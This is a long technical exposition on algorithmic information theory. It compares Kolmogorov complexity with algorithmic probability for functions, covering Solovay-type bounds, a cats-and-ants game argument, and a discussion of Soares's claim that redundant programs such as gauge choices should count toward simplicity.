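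The known bounds on the gap between K and the negative log-probability depend on whether the function is total. A total function, such as sorting, has a value for every input, and for these functions the gap is at most logarithmic. A partial function may be undefined for some inputs, because its programs run forever on them. An example is the function that takes a program and returns the number of steps it runs before halting. For partial functions, the best bound given below allows K to be about twice the negative log-probability.

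### Why the proof fails

The proof of the coding theorem uses an algorithm that adds a program's weight to a string's total as soon as the program halts and outputs that string. To do the same for a function f, the algorithm would have to confirm that a program computes f.

No algorithm can confirm every program that computes a total function f. Given any program q, we can write a program that, on input x, first runs q for x steps. If q has halted by then, the new program loops forever, and otherwise it returns f(x). It computes f exactly when q never halts. An algorithm that could confirm every program for f could therefore confirm that q never halts whenever this is true. Since we can confirm that q halts by running it, we could solve the halting problem.

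Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, uses the Rice–Shapiro theorem to show that no algorithm can list the programs that compute any given partial function. He also notes that deciding whether two programs compute the same function is harder than the halting problem. With an oracle for the halting problem (a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts), we could check inputs in turn until we found one on which the two programs differ. But if the programs agree on every input, the search would never end.

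Therefore, no finite set of rewriting rules accounts for all of a function's redundancy. A rule might delete an unused instruction or swap two steps whose order doesn't matter. If finitely many such rules could turn one program for f into every other, we could list all the programs for f by applying the rules in every possible order.

### What an oracle would restore

Suppose instead that we had an oracle for sameness, which decides whether two programs compute the same function. We could also use it to decide whether a program p is total, by comparing a program that runs p and then prints 0 with one that prints 0 immediately.

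With this oracle, an algorithm can go through all total programs, group them by the function they compute, and keep a running total of the weights in each group. Kraft's inequality applies to all total programs together, so the algorithm can reserve codewords for functions in the same way as for strings. To decode a codeword, a machine T finds the group it was reserved for and runs any program in that group. Every total function f gets a codeword of at most −log₂ m(f) + 2 bits.

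Combining T with U, as in the contrived machine for strings, gives a machine on which the gap is at most 3 bits for every total function. But this machine needs the oracle, so no real computer can simulate it.

An ordinary machine can also have a constant gap if we don't require it to accept translations of other machines' programs. A Friedberg numbering is a list that contains every computable partial function exactly once, along with an algorithm for running the function at any position. A comment under Lang's post proposes building a machine from such a list for a related problem. Each program first produces a number i, and the machine then runs the function at position i. Each function has only one position, so the coding theorem, applied to i as a finite string, limits the gap to a constant.

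No algorithm can translate ordinary programs into positions on this list. If one could, we could tell whether two programs compute the same function by comparing their positions. So a short program on an ordinary machine gives us no general way to find a short one on this machine.

### Which machines give the same answer?

A numbering assigns a partial function to each program and comes with an algorithm for running the programs. In a Gödel numbering, an algorithm can translate the programs of any other numbering into equivalent programs, but the translations may be much longer. For example, *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014) takes an ordinary numbering, moves the function with number e to number 2^e, and assigns the function that is undefined everywhere to all the remaining numbers. This is still a Gödel numbering, but a program whose number is about a million grows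 from 20 bits to about a million bits. Lang's example of a machine that changes the weights of hypotheses by more than a constant factor is wasteful in a similar way.

Claus-Peter Schnorr ruled this out by requiring the translation to add at most a constant number of bits. A numbering with this property is called an optimal Gödel numbering. Vereshchagin (2014), in *Short lists with short programs for functions*, constructs one by adding a header to each program. If the string p describes another numbering, the header consists of |p| zeros, a 1, and then p. For example, 101 gives the header 0001101. A program q from that numbering is translated by putting the header before it, which adds 2|p| + 1 bits.

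With an optimal numbering, K(f) depends on the machine only up to a constant. For m(f), translating programs from one machine to another must also keep different programs different, since merging them would lose some of the weight they contribute to m(f). Adding the same fixed header to every program keeps them different. On self-delimiting machines that accept such headers, both K(f) and −log₂ m(f) therefore depend on the machine only up to a constant.

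Schnorr also proved a stronger result, which *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) generalises. For any two effectively optimal numberings, an algorithm can pair every program of one with a program of the other so that paired programs compute the same function and differ in length by at most a constant. This result is for numberings without the prefix-free requirement, but it shows that the amount of redundancy is also largely independent of the machine.

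### Total functions

A program for a total function can print its values in order, so the branch-counting bound for endless sequences applies:

K(f) ≤ k + K(k) + c,

where k is −log₂ m(f) rounded up to a whole number. The program in that argument reads k and the number of a branch before it prints anything, so it is self-delimiting. The bound therefore covers sorting.

For a partial function, a program that prints the values in order gets stuck at the first undefined one. It could instead print the values as it finds them, but then the outputs no longer form a tree. Sequences that differ at one position can never become the same, while programs that have found values for different inputs may still end up with the same complete set. We also can't conclude that a value is undefined just because a program hasn't found it yet.

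### Partial functions as lists

Computing a partial function amounts to listing its graph, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). Given a program for f, we can run it on all inputs in parallel and list each pair when we find it. Conversely, given a program that lists the graph, we can compute f(x) by waiting for a pair that starts with x, which never appears if f(x) is undefined.

Each pair can be coded as a number, so we can consider programs that list sets of whole numbers. Let D(A) be the length of the shortest program that lists exactly the set A, and let R(A) be the probability that a machine lists exactly A when coin flips supply its input. The program need not halt, even if A is finite. D(A) doesn't include the bits needed to mark where the program ends, and making the program self-delimiting adds at most about 2 log₂ D(A) bits.

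R also includes runs in which the machine never stops reading coin flips. R(A) is at least a constant times m(A), the combined weight of the finite programs that list A, so upper bounds on program length in terms of R also hold for m.

Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if R(A) is positive, some deterministic program lists A. One proof uses a theorem of Lebesgue, which implies that after some finite series of coin flips, the machine lists exactly A in more than half of all continuations. A deterministic program can contain these flips and list each number as soon as more than half of the continuations have listed it, so it lists exactly the members of A. But the series may be arbitrarily long, so the proof gives no limit on D(A).

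Robert Solovay found a limit in 1977:

D(A) ≤ −3 log₂ R(A) + small terms,

where the small terms are logarithmic in −log₂ R(A). In 2007 Vereshchagin, in *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets*, reduced the factor from 3 to 2 for finite sets. Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, extended the factor of 2 to all sets, including the graphs of partial functions with infinitely many values. A function with a negative log-probability of 100 bits therefore has a program of about 200 bits or less, apart from the small terms.

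### Cats and ants

The factor of 2 comes from a two-player game. Bob has ants with a total mass of 1, which he can divide as finely as he likes, and Alice has a fixed number of cats. The ants and cats all start at the empty set and move among finite sets of numbers. They can move only from a set to a larger one that contains it, just as a list can only grow. Alice wins if, after each of her moves, there is a cat at every set where the ants have a mass of at least ε.

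An ant represents a sequence of coin flips, and its position is the set the machine has listed so far on that input. A cat represents a deterministic program. If Alice has a computable strategy that wins with N cats, a program can simulate the game and follow one cat, and specifying which cat takes about log₂ N bits. When R(A) is large enough for a finite set A, at least a fraction ε of the ants eventually settles at A, and so does one of the cats.

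At any time, at most 1/ε sets can hold a share ε of the ants. But Alice may need more cats than that, because the ants can regroup. Suppose ε is 1/4 and Alice has four cats. Bob first puts a quarter of the ants at each of the sets {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}, so Alice has to put one cat at each. He then moves half the ants at each of {1} and {2} to {1, 2}, which now holds a quarter of the ants. He also moves half the ants at each of {3} and {4} to {3, 4}.

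Alice must send a cat from {1} or {2} to {1, 2}, and another from {3} or {4} to {3, 4}. Suppose she sends the cats from {1} and {3}. Bob now moves the remaining ants at {1} and {3} to {1, 3}, where they again make up a quarter of the total. None of the cats can reach this set, because each is at a set that contains 2 or 4. If Alice had sent other cats, Bob could have chosen a different pair in the same way, so four cats are too few. Bob couldn't do this if the programs had to halt, because an ant would then have to stay at its final output.

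If 1/ε is a whole number K, then K(K + 1)/2 cats are enough, so ten are enough when ε is 1/4. The strategy comes from a game that Donald Martin devised. Alice assigns each cat a region, a group of ants that the cat can still follow because their sets all contain the cat's set. When Bob gathers a share 1/K of the ants at some set, Alice looks for a cat whose region includes at least one of them. She moves that cat to the set, and the ants there become its new region.

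The strategy makes sure that such a cat always exists. We can assume that each region contains exactly 1/K of the ants. Alice divides the regions into K ranks, with one region in rank 1, two in rank 2 and so on, so that regions of the same rank never overlap. The K regions in the top rank together contain all the ants, so at least one of them overlaps any group that Bob gathers. Alice picks an overlapping region from the lowest possible rank r, removes it and puts the new group in rank r − 1. This is allowed because the new group overlaps nothing in the lower ranks. Rank r − 1 now has r regions and rank r has r − 1, so she swaps the labels of the two ranks. If r is 1, she replaces the region with the new group and leaves the ranks as they are.

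Vereshchagin uses this strategy with K = 2^(k+1) to find a program for every finite set A with R(A) of at least 2^(−k). The share of the ants currently at A approaches R(A), so it eventually stays above half of 2^(−k). There are about 2^(2k+1) cats, so a program needs about 2k + 1 bits to name one, plus roughly 2 log₂ k bits to specify k, and the 2k term gives the factor of 2.

### From finite sets to infinite ones

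An ant that lists an infinite set S doesn't reach S in finite time, so the game doesn't apply directly. Solovay's method tracks the first n numbers of each set for larger and larger n, and it requires knowing how long to run the machine before its estimates are reliable. Vereshchagin's version of the proof supplies this information in a string of k + 1 bits, taken from the total probability of all sets whose probability is at least 2^(−k). These bits increase the factor from 2 to 3.

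Shekhovtsov and colleagues avoid them. They choose a limit of l bits and prove that if S has a probability of at least 2^(−k), then either a deterministic program within this limit lists S, or S has a finite subset F that no such program lists exactly. In the second case, some randomised machine lists F with a probability of at least about 2^(−k). The result for finite sets rules out this case when l is slightly larger than 2k, so S has a program of at most l bits.

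The randomised machine gives each ant a slow copy, which always stays at a subset of what the original ant has listed. Two rules move the slow copies:

- **Collecting.** Suppose that free slow copies with a total mass of at least 2^(−k−2) are at subsets of some finite set F, while their originals have already listed all of F. The machine moves these copies to F and freezes them there.
- **Scattering.** If a cat arrives at exactly F, the machine releases the copies frozen there, and each jumps to the current position of its original.

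The slow copies of the ants that list S can't all remain free from some point on. If they did, they would stop moving, and enough of them would eventually be at subsets of the part of S up to some number n, while their originals had listed all of that part. The collecting rule would then have frozen them.

So at least one slow copy either stays frozen forever or gets scattered infinitely often. If it stays frozen at F, no cat arrives there again, so no program of at most l bits lists exactly F. The copies frozen with it also remain at F, so the randomised machine lists F with probability at least 2^(−k−2).

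If it gets scattered infinitely often, some cat must cause infinitely many of the scatterings, because there are only finitely many cats. Each time, that cat's set matches the slow copy's set, which contains everything its original had listed by the previous scattering and nothing outside S. The cat therefore lists all of S and nothing else. The machine needs k and l, but specifying them adds only a logarithmic number of bits.

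### How small can the factor be?

The factor can't be less than 1, because a short program gives its set a high probability. Whether it can be less than 2 is an open question. In 2002 Mikhail Ageev proved that Martin's game requires a number of regions proportional to K², so a better strategy for that game can't reduce the factor.

The game with cats and ants might still require fewer cats. Alice can turn any strategy for Martin's game into one for this game, but Ageev's lower bound doesn't carry over. If Alice had a computable strategy that won with a constant times (1/ε)^1.5 cats, the factor would fall to 1.5 for all sets. Conversely, if for some fixed constant Bob could beat that many cats for arbitrarily small ε, infinitely many finite sets would need a factor of at least 1.5. According to Shekhovtsov and colleagues, the only known lower bound on the number of cats is of order 1/ε.

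None of these results proves that the gap for whole functions grows. Bob's win against four cats is compatible with a constant gap, which would allow Alice a fixed multiple of 1/ε cats. Gács's and Day's lower bounds apply to the beginnings of sequences, not to whole functions. There is also no proof that the gap is constant for ordinary machines, so the question is open.

### Sets with a simple member

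We can also treat the programs for a total function f as a set of strings. The probability that a random program prints a member of this set is m(f), up to a constant factor. If a member has low complexity as a string, f has a short program that produces that string and then runs it. The gap for f is therefore, up to a constant, the difference between the complexity of the simplest member and the negative log-probability of the set.

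For sets in general, the difference can be large. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) illustrates this with much the same example as the one given earlier for sequences, the set of n-bit strings whose complexity is close to n. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, proved that a finite set like this must carry a lot of information about the halting problem. In Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, this information is I(D : H) = K(D) − K(D|H), the number of bits by which a full record H of which programs halt would shorten the description of D. Up to logarithmic terms, the theorem states that

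min K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(D) + I(D : H), with the minimum over all x in D.

A random list of strings is likely to contain a member of any given set whose total probability is large. Suppose D is a typical member of a simple random collection of sets, each with a probability of at least 1/1,024 under some computable distribution. If we draw 10,240 strings from this distribution, the chance that all of them miss a given set is about 1 in 22,000. So some fixed list of this size must miss at most that share of the collection, and an algorithm can find one by searching. Unless D is one of the rare exceptions, the list contains a member of D, and 14 bits are enough to give its position. A program that outputs this member also has to describe the collection. A set that is not typical of any simple collection must carry a lot of information about which programs halt.

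The theorem limits where a large gap for a function f could come from. If the gap were 100 bits, every finite set of programs for f that has at least half of their total probability would have to carry roughly 100 bits of information about halting, apart from logarithmic terms. Ordinary redundancy doesn't have this property. For example, if 2^50 programs differ only in 50 bits that have no effect, an algorithm can generate all of them from one template, and setting those bits to zero gives a program that is easy to describe.

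The theorem does not give a constant bound, though, because the complete set of programs for f up to some length can contain a lot of information about halting. Suppose f is total. For any short enough program q, the set includes the program that computes f but loops forever if q halts, exactly when q never halts. We could therefore use the set to work out which of the short programs q halt.

Even when a short program exists, it may be hard to find. For strings, there is an algorithm that takes any x and lists about |x|² candidates, one of which is a program for x within a constant of the shortest. We can't give an algorithm all the values of a function with infinitely many inputs, but we can give it a program p for the function. Vereshchagin proved that if an algorithm always halts and its list always contains a program for the same function within ε bits of the shortest, then for infinitely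 many p the list has at least about 2^(|p|−ε) entries. When ε is small, this is hardly better than trying every string up to the length of p.

### Is the gap constant?

The readers who claimed a constant gap relied on a theorem that doesn't apply to functions. Lang's objection shows that the usual proof fails, but it doesn't prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. So he says only that the result "likely fails" for functions unless someone finds an entirely different proof. His doubt is reasonable, since Levin's similar conjecture for the beginnings of sequences turned out to be false.

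For sorting and other total functions, the disagreement is over a logarithmic term. When the negative log-probability is 1,000 bits, this term is at most about 17 bits, which could easily be smaller than the constant. For partial functions, much more is uncertain, because the known bound would allow a gap of about 1,000 bits.

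## Should having many programs count as being simple?

The bounds in the previous sections limit how far apart the two measures can be, but they don't settle which one better matches our idea of simplicity. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares argues that having many programs should count toward a thing's simplicity. Many of the bits in a program record arbitrary choices, and he thinks a choice that makes no difference shouldn't make a thing more complex.

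### The bits spent on conventions

Soares's example is a program that draws a three-dimensional scene, such as a room. The programmer has to decide which point has the coordinates (0, 0, 0), perhaps the room's centre or a corner, and which way each axis points. These decisions take up space in the program. But they don't seem to make it more complicated in the way that extra loops and if-statements do, because a program of about the same length would draw the same room under any other convention.

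Suppose the room itself takes 300 bits to describe and there are 256 conventions for its coordinates, because the origin can be in any of eight corners, the three axes can point forwards or backwards in eight combinations, and there are four possible units of length. If naming a convention takes 8 bits, each of the 256 programs has 308 bits. If the room has no other programs, K is 308. The total weight is 256 × 2^(−308) = 2^(−300), so the negative log-probability is 300, the same as the number of bits needed to describe the room without the convention. In general, the negative log-probability for a set S of equally long programs is log₂ |S| bits less than the length of each program.

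The saving is smaller if one convention has a shorter name than the rest. Suppose the language has a default convention that takes 1 bit to select, and the names of the other 255 share the remaining half of the available weight. The programs' total weight is still 2^(−300), but the shortest program now has only 301 bits. K exceeds the 300 bits given by the total weight by the length of the shortest convention name, which can be far less than log₂ of the number of conventions.

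Soares discusses a similar case, in which the program uses a library of ready-made code with its own conventions. If the program follows those conventions, it doesn't need code to convert between coordinates. He replies that we should consider the library and the program together, which makes the choice of conventions arbitrary again, because the library's author could have used different ones.

### Where the extra programs come from

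Sorting has a different kind of redundancy, because quicksort and bubblesort are different methods and no relabeling turns one into the other. Their programs are unlikely to have the same length. If the shortest sorting program has 200 bits and a program for another method has 205, the second has 1/32 of the first's weight, so including it lowers the negative log-probability by only about 0.04 bits. It would take 32 such programs to lower it by one bit.

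Unused code gives every function infinitely many programs, but it may add little weight. Suppose a language has a 3-bit instruction that does nothing, and that programmers can put it only at the start of a program. One copy divides the program's weight by 8, two copies divide it by 64, and so on. The total weight of all the versions is

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7

times the weight of the original. This saves log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, for every function.

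If the idle instruction can go between any two others, each possible position contributes another factor of 8/7. A program with 100 instructions then gains almost 10 bits more than one with 50, as if each instruction were 0.19 bits shorter. K doesn't include this reduction directly, but a long program can achieve it by starting with an interpreter for a second language that has no idle instruction. Removing that instruction frees an eighth of the available codes, so the remaining instructions can have codes 0.19 bits shorter on average.

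Soares's intuition about arbitrary choices applies best to conventions. A program that uses coordinates has to put the origin somewhere, but no program has to contain useless instructions. If simplicity is meant to be a property of the function, it's hard to see why a function should become simpler because a language allows more ways to add useless instructions. The better reason for counting programs with unused code is that algorithmic probability is the chance that random bits form a program for the function, and random bits can form programs with or without unused code.

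### Redundancy that cancels

We usually want to know how simple something is in order to compare it with a rival. If both have the same proportion of extra programs, the redundancy cancels. Suppose that every program for hypothesis A has 20 bits, and every program for hypothesis B has 22:

| Programs for A | Programs for B | K of A and B | −log₂ of weight of A and B | Simpler by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
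| 256 | 256 | 20 and 22 | 12 and 14 | A, by 2 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 20 and 22 | 20 and 19 | B, by 1 bit |
| 256 | 2,048 | 20 and 22 | 12 and 11 | B, by 1 bit |

With 256 programs each, both hypotheses save 8 bits and A keeps its 2-bit lead. Similarly, rival theories of planetary motion all need an origin and a set of axes, so the freedom to choose these doesn't favour any of them. The other two rows match each other because B has eight times as many programs as A in both.

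Redundancy is also easy to add to any theory. We can replace any 8-bit number x in a program with two 8-bit numbers u and v and an instruction to compute u − v modulo 256. Each of the 256 values of v has a u that gives back x, so we get 256 equivalent programs. Each is longer than the original by 8 bits plus the length of the subtraction instruction. Having 256 programs offsets the 8 extra bits, so their combined weight is lower than the original's only because of the subtraction instruction. This works for every theory that contains such a number, so it can't favour one over another. A redundant formulation makes a theory simpler than its rivals only if it is shorter than the alternatives when we ignore the bits spent on the arbitrary choice.

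### Gauge symmetry

Soares thinks the laws of physics are redundant in this useful way. Under relativity, anyone describing the positions of particles must choose an origin, an orientation and a state of motion that counts as rest, and the laws take the same form whatever the choice. Giving the particles' positions relative to one another might avoid the choice of origin, but Soares replies that the description still has to list the particles in some order.

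His main example is gauge symmetry, a freedom to change the mathematical description of a system without changing anything observable. It appears in the theory of electricity and magnetism. The electric field E and the magnetic field B each have three components at every point, but physicists usually calculate them from two other quantities, the scalar potential φ and the vector potential A:

B = ∇ × A,  E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t.

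Here ∇ × A measures how A circulates around a point, ∇φ measures how φ changes from place to place, and ∂A/∂t is the rate at which A changes with time. The potentials have four components instead of the fields' six, and two of Maxwell's four equations then hold automatically.

Many different potentials give the same fields. Take any smooth function Λ of place and time, and replace

φ with φ − ∂Λ/∂t, and A with A + ∇Λ.

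The changes cancel when we calculate E and B. For example, Λ = −100t adds 100 volts to φ everywhere, which no voltmeter can detect because voltmeters measure only differences in potential. Since Λ can vary from point to point, there are infinitely many such changes. Choosing one set of potentials from all those that give the same fields is called choosing a gauge. In quantum mechanics, a change of gauge also rotates the phase of the wavefunction by an angle that depends on the positions and charges of the particles.

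Soares infers from this that our laws have a high K and a low negative log-probability. On his account, a program that simulates physics must specify a gauge, which takes many bits, but any of the enormous number of possible gauges works equally well. He argues that if Occam's razor implies we should expect a simple world, then the world itself is evidence about which kind of simplicity the razor refers to.

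Soares also notes that if we rotate the phases of electrons by different amounts in different places, their motion seems to need an extra force. The electromagnetic field accounts for this force, so the laws stay the same under the rotation. He concludes that, in the language in which physics is simple, adding a field must add less complexity than breaking the symmetry. He repeatedly warns that his grasp of gauge theory is tenuous.

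### Choosing a cheap gauge

The argument doesn't account for the fact that K includes only the bits needed for the gauge that is shortest to specify. Suppose a simulation stores the gauge function Λ to 8 bits of precision at a million points, using 8 million bits in total. There are then 2^8,000,000 programs that differ only in Λ. But a short loop can set Λ to zero everywhere, so the shortest program needs far fewer than 8 million bits to specify the gauge.

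Soares suspects that no gauge is canonical, just as no state of motion is the true state of rest, and that picking one therefore requires a lot of data. But the shortest program can use any short rule to pick a gauge, even if that gauge isn't canonical. One such rule is ∇ · A = 0, which physicists call the Coulomb gauge. For fields that fade away at large distances, this rule leaves only one possible A. The gap due to the choice of gauge is then at most about the length of the rule.

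### Naming the whole class

When no member of a class of equivalent descriptions takes especially few bits to specify, a program can save bits by specifying the class instead of one of its members. For example, suppose we want to record the positions of 10 identical particles, each at a different one of 2^20 possible locations. A list takes 200 bits, so it has weight 2^(−200), but 10!, or about 3.6 million, different lists describe the same arrangement. Their combined weight is about 2^(−178), saving nearly 22 bits.

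A program could instead number all the sets of 10 locations and specify the right one by its number. There are about 2^178 such sets, so the number takes about 178 bits. The program also needs a decoder to turn the number back into a set of locations. If the decoder has 100 bits, this method is worse than a plain list. For 1,000 particles, however, a list takes 20,000 bits and the number only about 11,470, so this method saves about 8,430 bits even with the decoder included. The saving from counting every order grows without limit as we add particles, but the gap between the resulting total and the length of the shortest program never exceeds the length of the decoder, plus a bit for rounding.

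Levin's coding theorem does the same for all finite strings, using a single decoder. Several readers pointed this out to Soares, and he added a note to his post accepting it. In the note he supposes, generously, that the constant is 10 bits. Then a cluster of long programs, each with its own gauge, can have at most 1,024 times the weight of the best single program. That program might run through all the gauges and check each one in some way.

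Soares replied that even a bounded difference can matter. With a constant of 10 bits, one world might get 99 percent of its weight from its shortest program, while another gets about a tenth of a percent from its shortest. He thinks our world is close to the second case, with a cluster of programs that outweighs the shortest one by a factor of perhaps 512. In the discussion under the post, he also questioned why anyone would want to single out one program when we could think of ourselves as living in a great many.

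The factor of 512 is only an illustration. Estimating the real factor would require the length of the shortest program for physics in some language and the total weight of all the other programs for physics, and nobody knows either.

The reply also depends on being able to sort the programs by what they do. Equivalent gauges give the same observations, so an algorithm that generates finite records of observations can add the gauges' weights as the records appear. No algorithm can do this in general for whole functions, so the constant bound is unproven for them.

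### How much evidence could physics provide?

The negative log-probability never exceeds K, so every possible world looks at least as simple when we count all its programs as when we consider only the shortest. A large gap between the two measures is therefore not enough to favour algorithmic probability as the right one. We need to know whether the gap for our world is unusually large.

We can make this precise by comparing two hypotheses about how a world x comes to be the actual one. Under the first, its probability is proportional to m(x), and under the second, to 2^(−K(x)). Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives the number of bits of evidence for the first hypothesis:

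gap(x) − log₂ (average of 2^gap over all worlds),

where the average gives each world the weight 2^(−K). If every world had a gap of 9 bits, the two terms would be equal and observing our world would provide no evidence at all. If ours had a gap of 9 bits and the average of 2^gap were 64, the evidence would be 9 − 6 = 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1.

Soares's physical examples show that our laws have many equivalent formulations, but not that they have more of them, weighted by length, than other laws that a program could specify. A world with no gauge symmetry could have just as much redundancy from other sources, in which case the effect would again cancel between rivals.

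Soares's point about conventions doesn't depend on the physics. When all |S| choices work equally well, having to make one doesn't increase the negative log-probability. It does increase K, but by no more than the number of bits needed to specify the simplest choice, or to write a decoder that makes choosing unnecessary.

### Was the argument new?

Readers who knew algorithmic information theory said the point was familiar. One reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, agreed with the point but had learned it in a university course, and was frustrated that Soares presented it as a correction to the field. Another reader thought the main contribution was the more specific claim that a choice adds no complexity when any option would do, but the reviewer considered that obvious too. A former student of Marcus Hutter recalled that Hutter had taught the relation between the two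 measures in a 2014 course.

Soares also conjectured that many theorems in the field would become simpler if they used his measure instead of K, though he became less confident after learning about the coding theorem. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* provides some support for the conjecture, since Lang says avoiding K leads to more elegant results with simpler proofs.

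### Redundancy depends on the language

The number of programs for a function depends partly on how the language was designed. A designer could reserve a 20-bit header so that any program starting with it computes the sorting function, whatever the next 10 bits are. Sorting would gain 1,024 programs of 30 bits each, though the function itself would be unchanged. Another designer could require those 10 bits to be zeros, which would leave only one of these programs. The invariance theorem limits the effect to a constant for any two given universal machines, but Soares's argument from physics is about differences no larger than a constant.

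The size of the gap also depends on whether programs can use random numbers. In the room example, a program could request 8 random bits and use them to select a convention. It would draw the same room whatever the bits were, so it would need only 300 bits plus the instruction that requests the random ones. Soares acknowledges that K performs better in such a language, because it comes closer to his own measure. He still prefers to count all the programs, since several probabilistic programs can produce the same thing.

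### Describing strings by their symmetries

Gauge symmetries act on descriptions and leave the thing described unchanged. Other symmetries act on the strings themselves, and we can describe a string by the ones that leave it unchanged. In 2000, Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré proved that a string's shortest description of this kind has the same length as its shortest program, up to a constant. Banerjee's *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) restates their result in terms of probability.

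A symmetry here is any computable rule that rearranges the set of all finite strings, so that each string goes to exactly one place and each place receives exactly one string. If the rule leaves x where it is and moves every other string, it identifies x. For a group G of symmetries, let m_G(x) be the probability that a random program describes a symmetry in G that identifies x. Banerjee proves that

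−log₂ m_G(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a difference of at most a constant, provided that an algorithm can turn any string x into a symmetry in G that identifies it.

The proof translates between programs for x and programs for symmetries that identify x. Given a program for such a symmetry, we can apply the symmetry to one string after another until we find the one it doesn't move. This gives an ordinary program for x that is longer by a constant. In the other direction, we run a program for x and then construct a suitable symmetry from its output. For the group of all computable symmetries, Banerjee uses a construction from the 2000 paper, which flips the last bit of every string except x. The string that would have been swapped with x now has no partner, and neither does the empty string, which has no last bit, so the symmetry swaps these two. For example, the symmetry for 10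 swaps 0 with 1, 00 with 01, and 11 with the empty string.

The theorem doesn't support the claim that symmetry makes things simple. The construction works for every string x, including a random one, and the symmetry it produces has a long description exactly when x is complex. Banerjee notes that all strings are equally easy to identify in group-theoretic terms, because swapping the names of x and another string y turns any symmetry for x into one for y. The theorem also concerns single finite strings, for which K and the negative log-probability already agree up to a constant.

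The paper claims slightly more than it proves. It states that the two measures agree exactly when G meets the condition, but proves only that the condition is sufficient. It also describes m_G as lower semicomputable, although the proof only approximates m_G to within a constant factor, and the paper lists as an open problem whether m_G itself is lower semicomputable.

Without the condition, the difficulty is much the same as for functions. We can confirm that a symmetry leaves x in place, but we can't confirm in any finite number of trials that it moves every other string. Banerjee asks whether the gap between the shortest description and the negative log-probability is unbounded for any group.

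### Symmetries that save bits

Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, takes an approach that is closer to Soares's idea. Instead of identifying x directly, we specify a group of symmetries and the orbit of x, which is the set of strings that the group can turn x into. We then give the position of x within that orbit. If U is the group and stab(x) is the part of it that leaves x unchanged, the position takes

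log₂ |U| − log₂ |stab(x)|

bits. Each doubling of the number of symmetries that preserve x saves one bit, just as each doubling of the number of equal-length programs does in Soares's measure.

For example, let U consist of all the ways to shuffle the positions of 8 bits. The string 00000000 is the only one in its orbit, so specifying its position there takes 0 bits. The orbit of 11110000 contains all 70 strings with four ones, so specifying a position in it takes about 6.1 bits. This orbit includes 10101010, even though that string has an obvious pattern. If U contains only rotations instead, the pattern makes the position shorter to specify. Rotating 10101010 can produce only one other string, so its position takes 1 bit, while the position of 11010010 takes 3. To compare the full descriptions, we also have to count the bits needed to specify the group and the orbit.

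A string can have structure that a whole family of symmetries fails to capture. Banerjee considers the symmetries that treat a string as a column of bits and multiply it by an invertible matrix, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Some strings can be described almost as briefly as possible by specifying a set that has a short description and the string's position in that set. But no orbit of these linear symmetries does equally well unless specifying the orbit takes about as many bits as the shortest program for the whole string. Banerjee concludes that a failed search for symmetries shows only that the string has little structure of that kind, not that it is random. So the number of symmetries that preserve an object can't replace either measure of its simplicity.

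### When are two descriptions of the same thing?

Philosophers have also tried to measure the complexity of scientific theories by their symmetries. An object with more symmetry is usually thought to have less structure. A blank plane looks the same after any shift, but marking one point as the centre adds structure and destroys that symmetry. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Tasoff, 2023) reports that philosophers at two University of California campuses examined whether they could use this idea to measure how much structure a theory has. They came to doubt that symmetry would provide the framework they needed, although they could explain why it is such a good guide to structure.

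The measure they considered applies to the mathematical object that a theory describes, whereas Soares counts the ways of writing the theory down. To count several descriptions together, we also have to decide whether they describe the same world. Philosophers disagree about this. For instance, if everything in the universe were one metre further to the left, some would call it a different world that looks the same, and others would call it the same world.

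Luc discusses several principles according to which models related by a symmetry are physically equivalent. Under one of the more liberal versions, each model can represent many physical situations, but models related by a symmetry must represent the same ones. Luc considers several proposed counterexamples and finds that none meets all the conditions needed for the argument against equivalence to succeed.

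The answer affects the two measures differently. Suppose 256 programs of 308 bits each describe the same universe in a different position, and all lead to the same observations. If these are 256 different worlds, each has a negative log-probability of 308 bits, but if they are one world, it has 300. The observations have a total probability of 2^(−300) in both cases, so someone who only wants to predict observations can add up the programs' probabilities without deciding how many worlds there are.

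## What does cross-entropy have to do with it?

Soares named his post after cross-entropy, a quantity from Shannon's theory of communication, which describes sources of messages. We can apply the theory to an individual object by treating the object as a source that always emits the same message.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

*Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* (2025) gives an example of a source P that emits four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If every codeword has two bits, the average is 2 bits per message. The prefix-free codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 do better, because the commonest message has the shortest one:

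1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Each of these codewords has −log₂ P(x) bits, where x is its message. The average of −log₂ P(x) is the entropy of P:

H(P) = Σ P(x) × (−log₂ P(x)).

Shannon proved that no prefix-free code has an average length below the entropy, and that some code comes within one bit of it. Entropy also measures how uncertain we are about the next message, and it is zero only when one message has probability 1.

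Now suppose that the messages come from P, but we designed the code for another distribution, Q. The average length, ignoring rounding, is the cross-entropy of P relative to Q:

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × (−log₂ Q(x)).

If Q gives each of the four messages a probability of 1/4, every codeword has 2 bits and the cross-entropy is 2. This exceeds the entropy by 0.25 bits, which is the price of using the wrong distribution. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

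D(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

### A function as a distribution

To apply these definitions to a function f, Soares turns it into the distribution δ that gives f probability 1 and every other function probability 0. Random programs supply the other distribution, m. In the cross-entropy of δ relative to m, every term except the one for f is multiplied by zero, so

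H(δ, m) = −log₂ m(f).

The cross-entropy of δ relative to m is the negative log-probability of f under m. Since δ has zero entropy, this is also the divergence D(δ‖m). For the function with two 17-bit programs, all three quantities are 16 bits. The order of the distributions matters: the cross-entropy of m relative to δ is infinite, because random programs sometimes compute functions other than f, and δ gives those functions probability 0.

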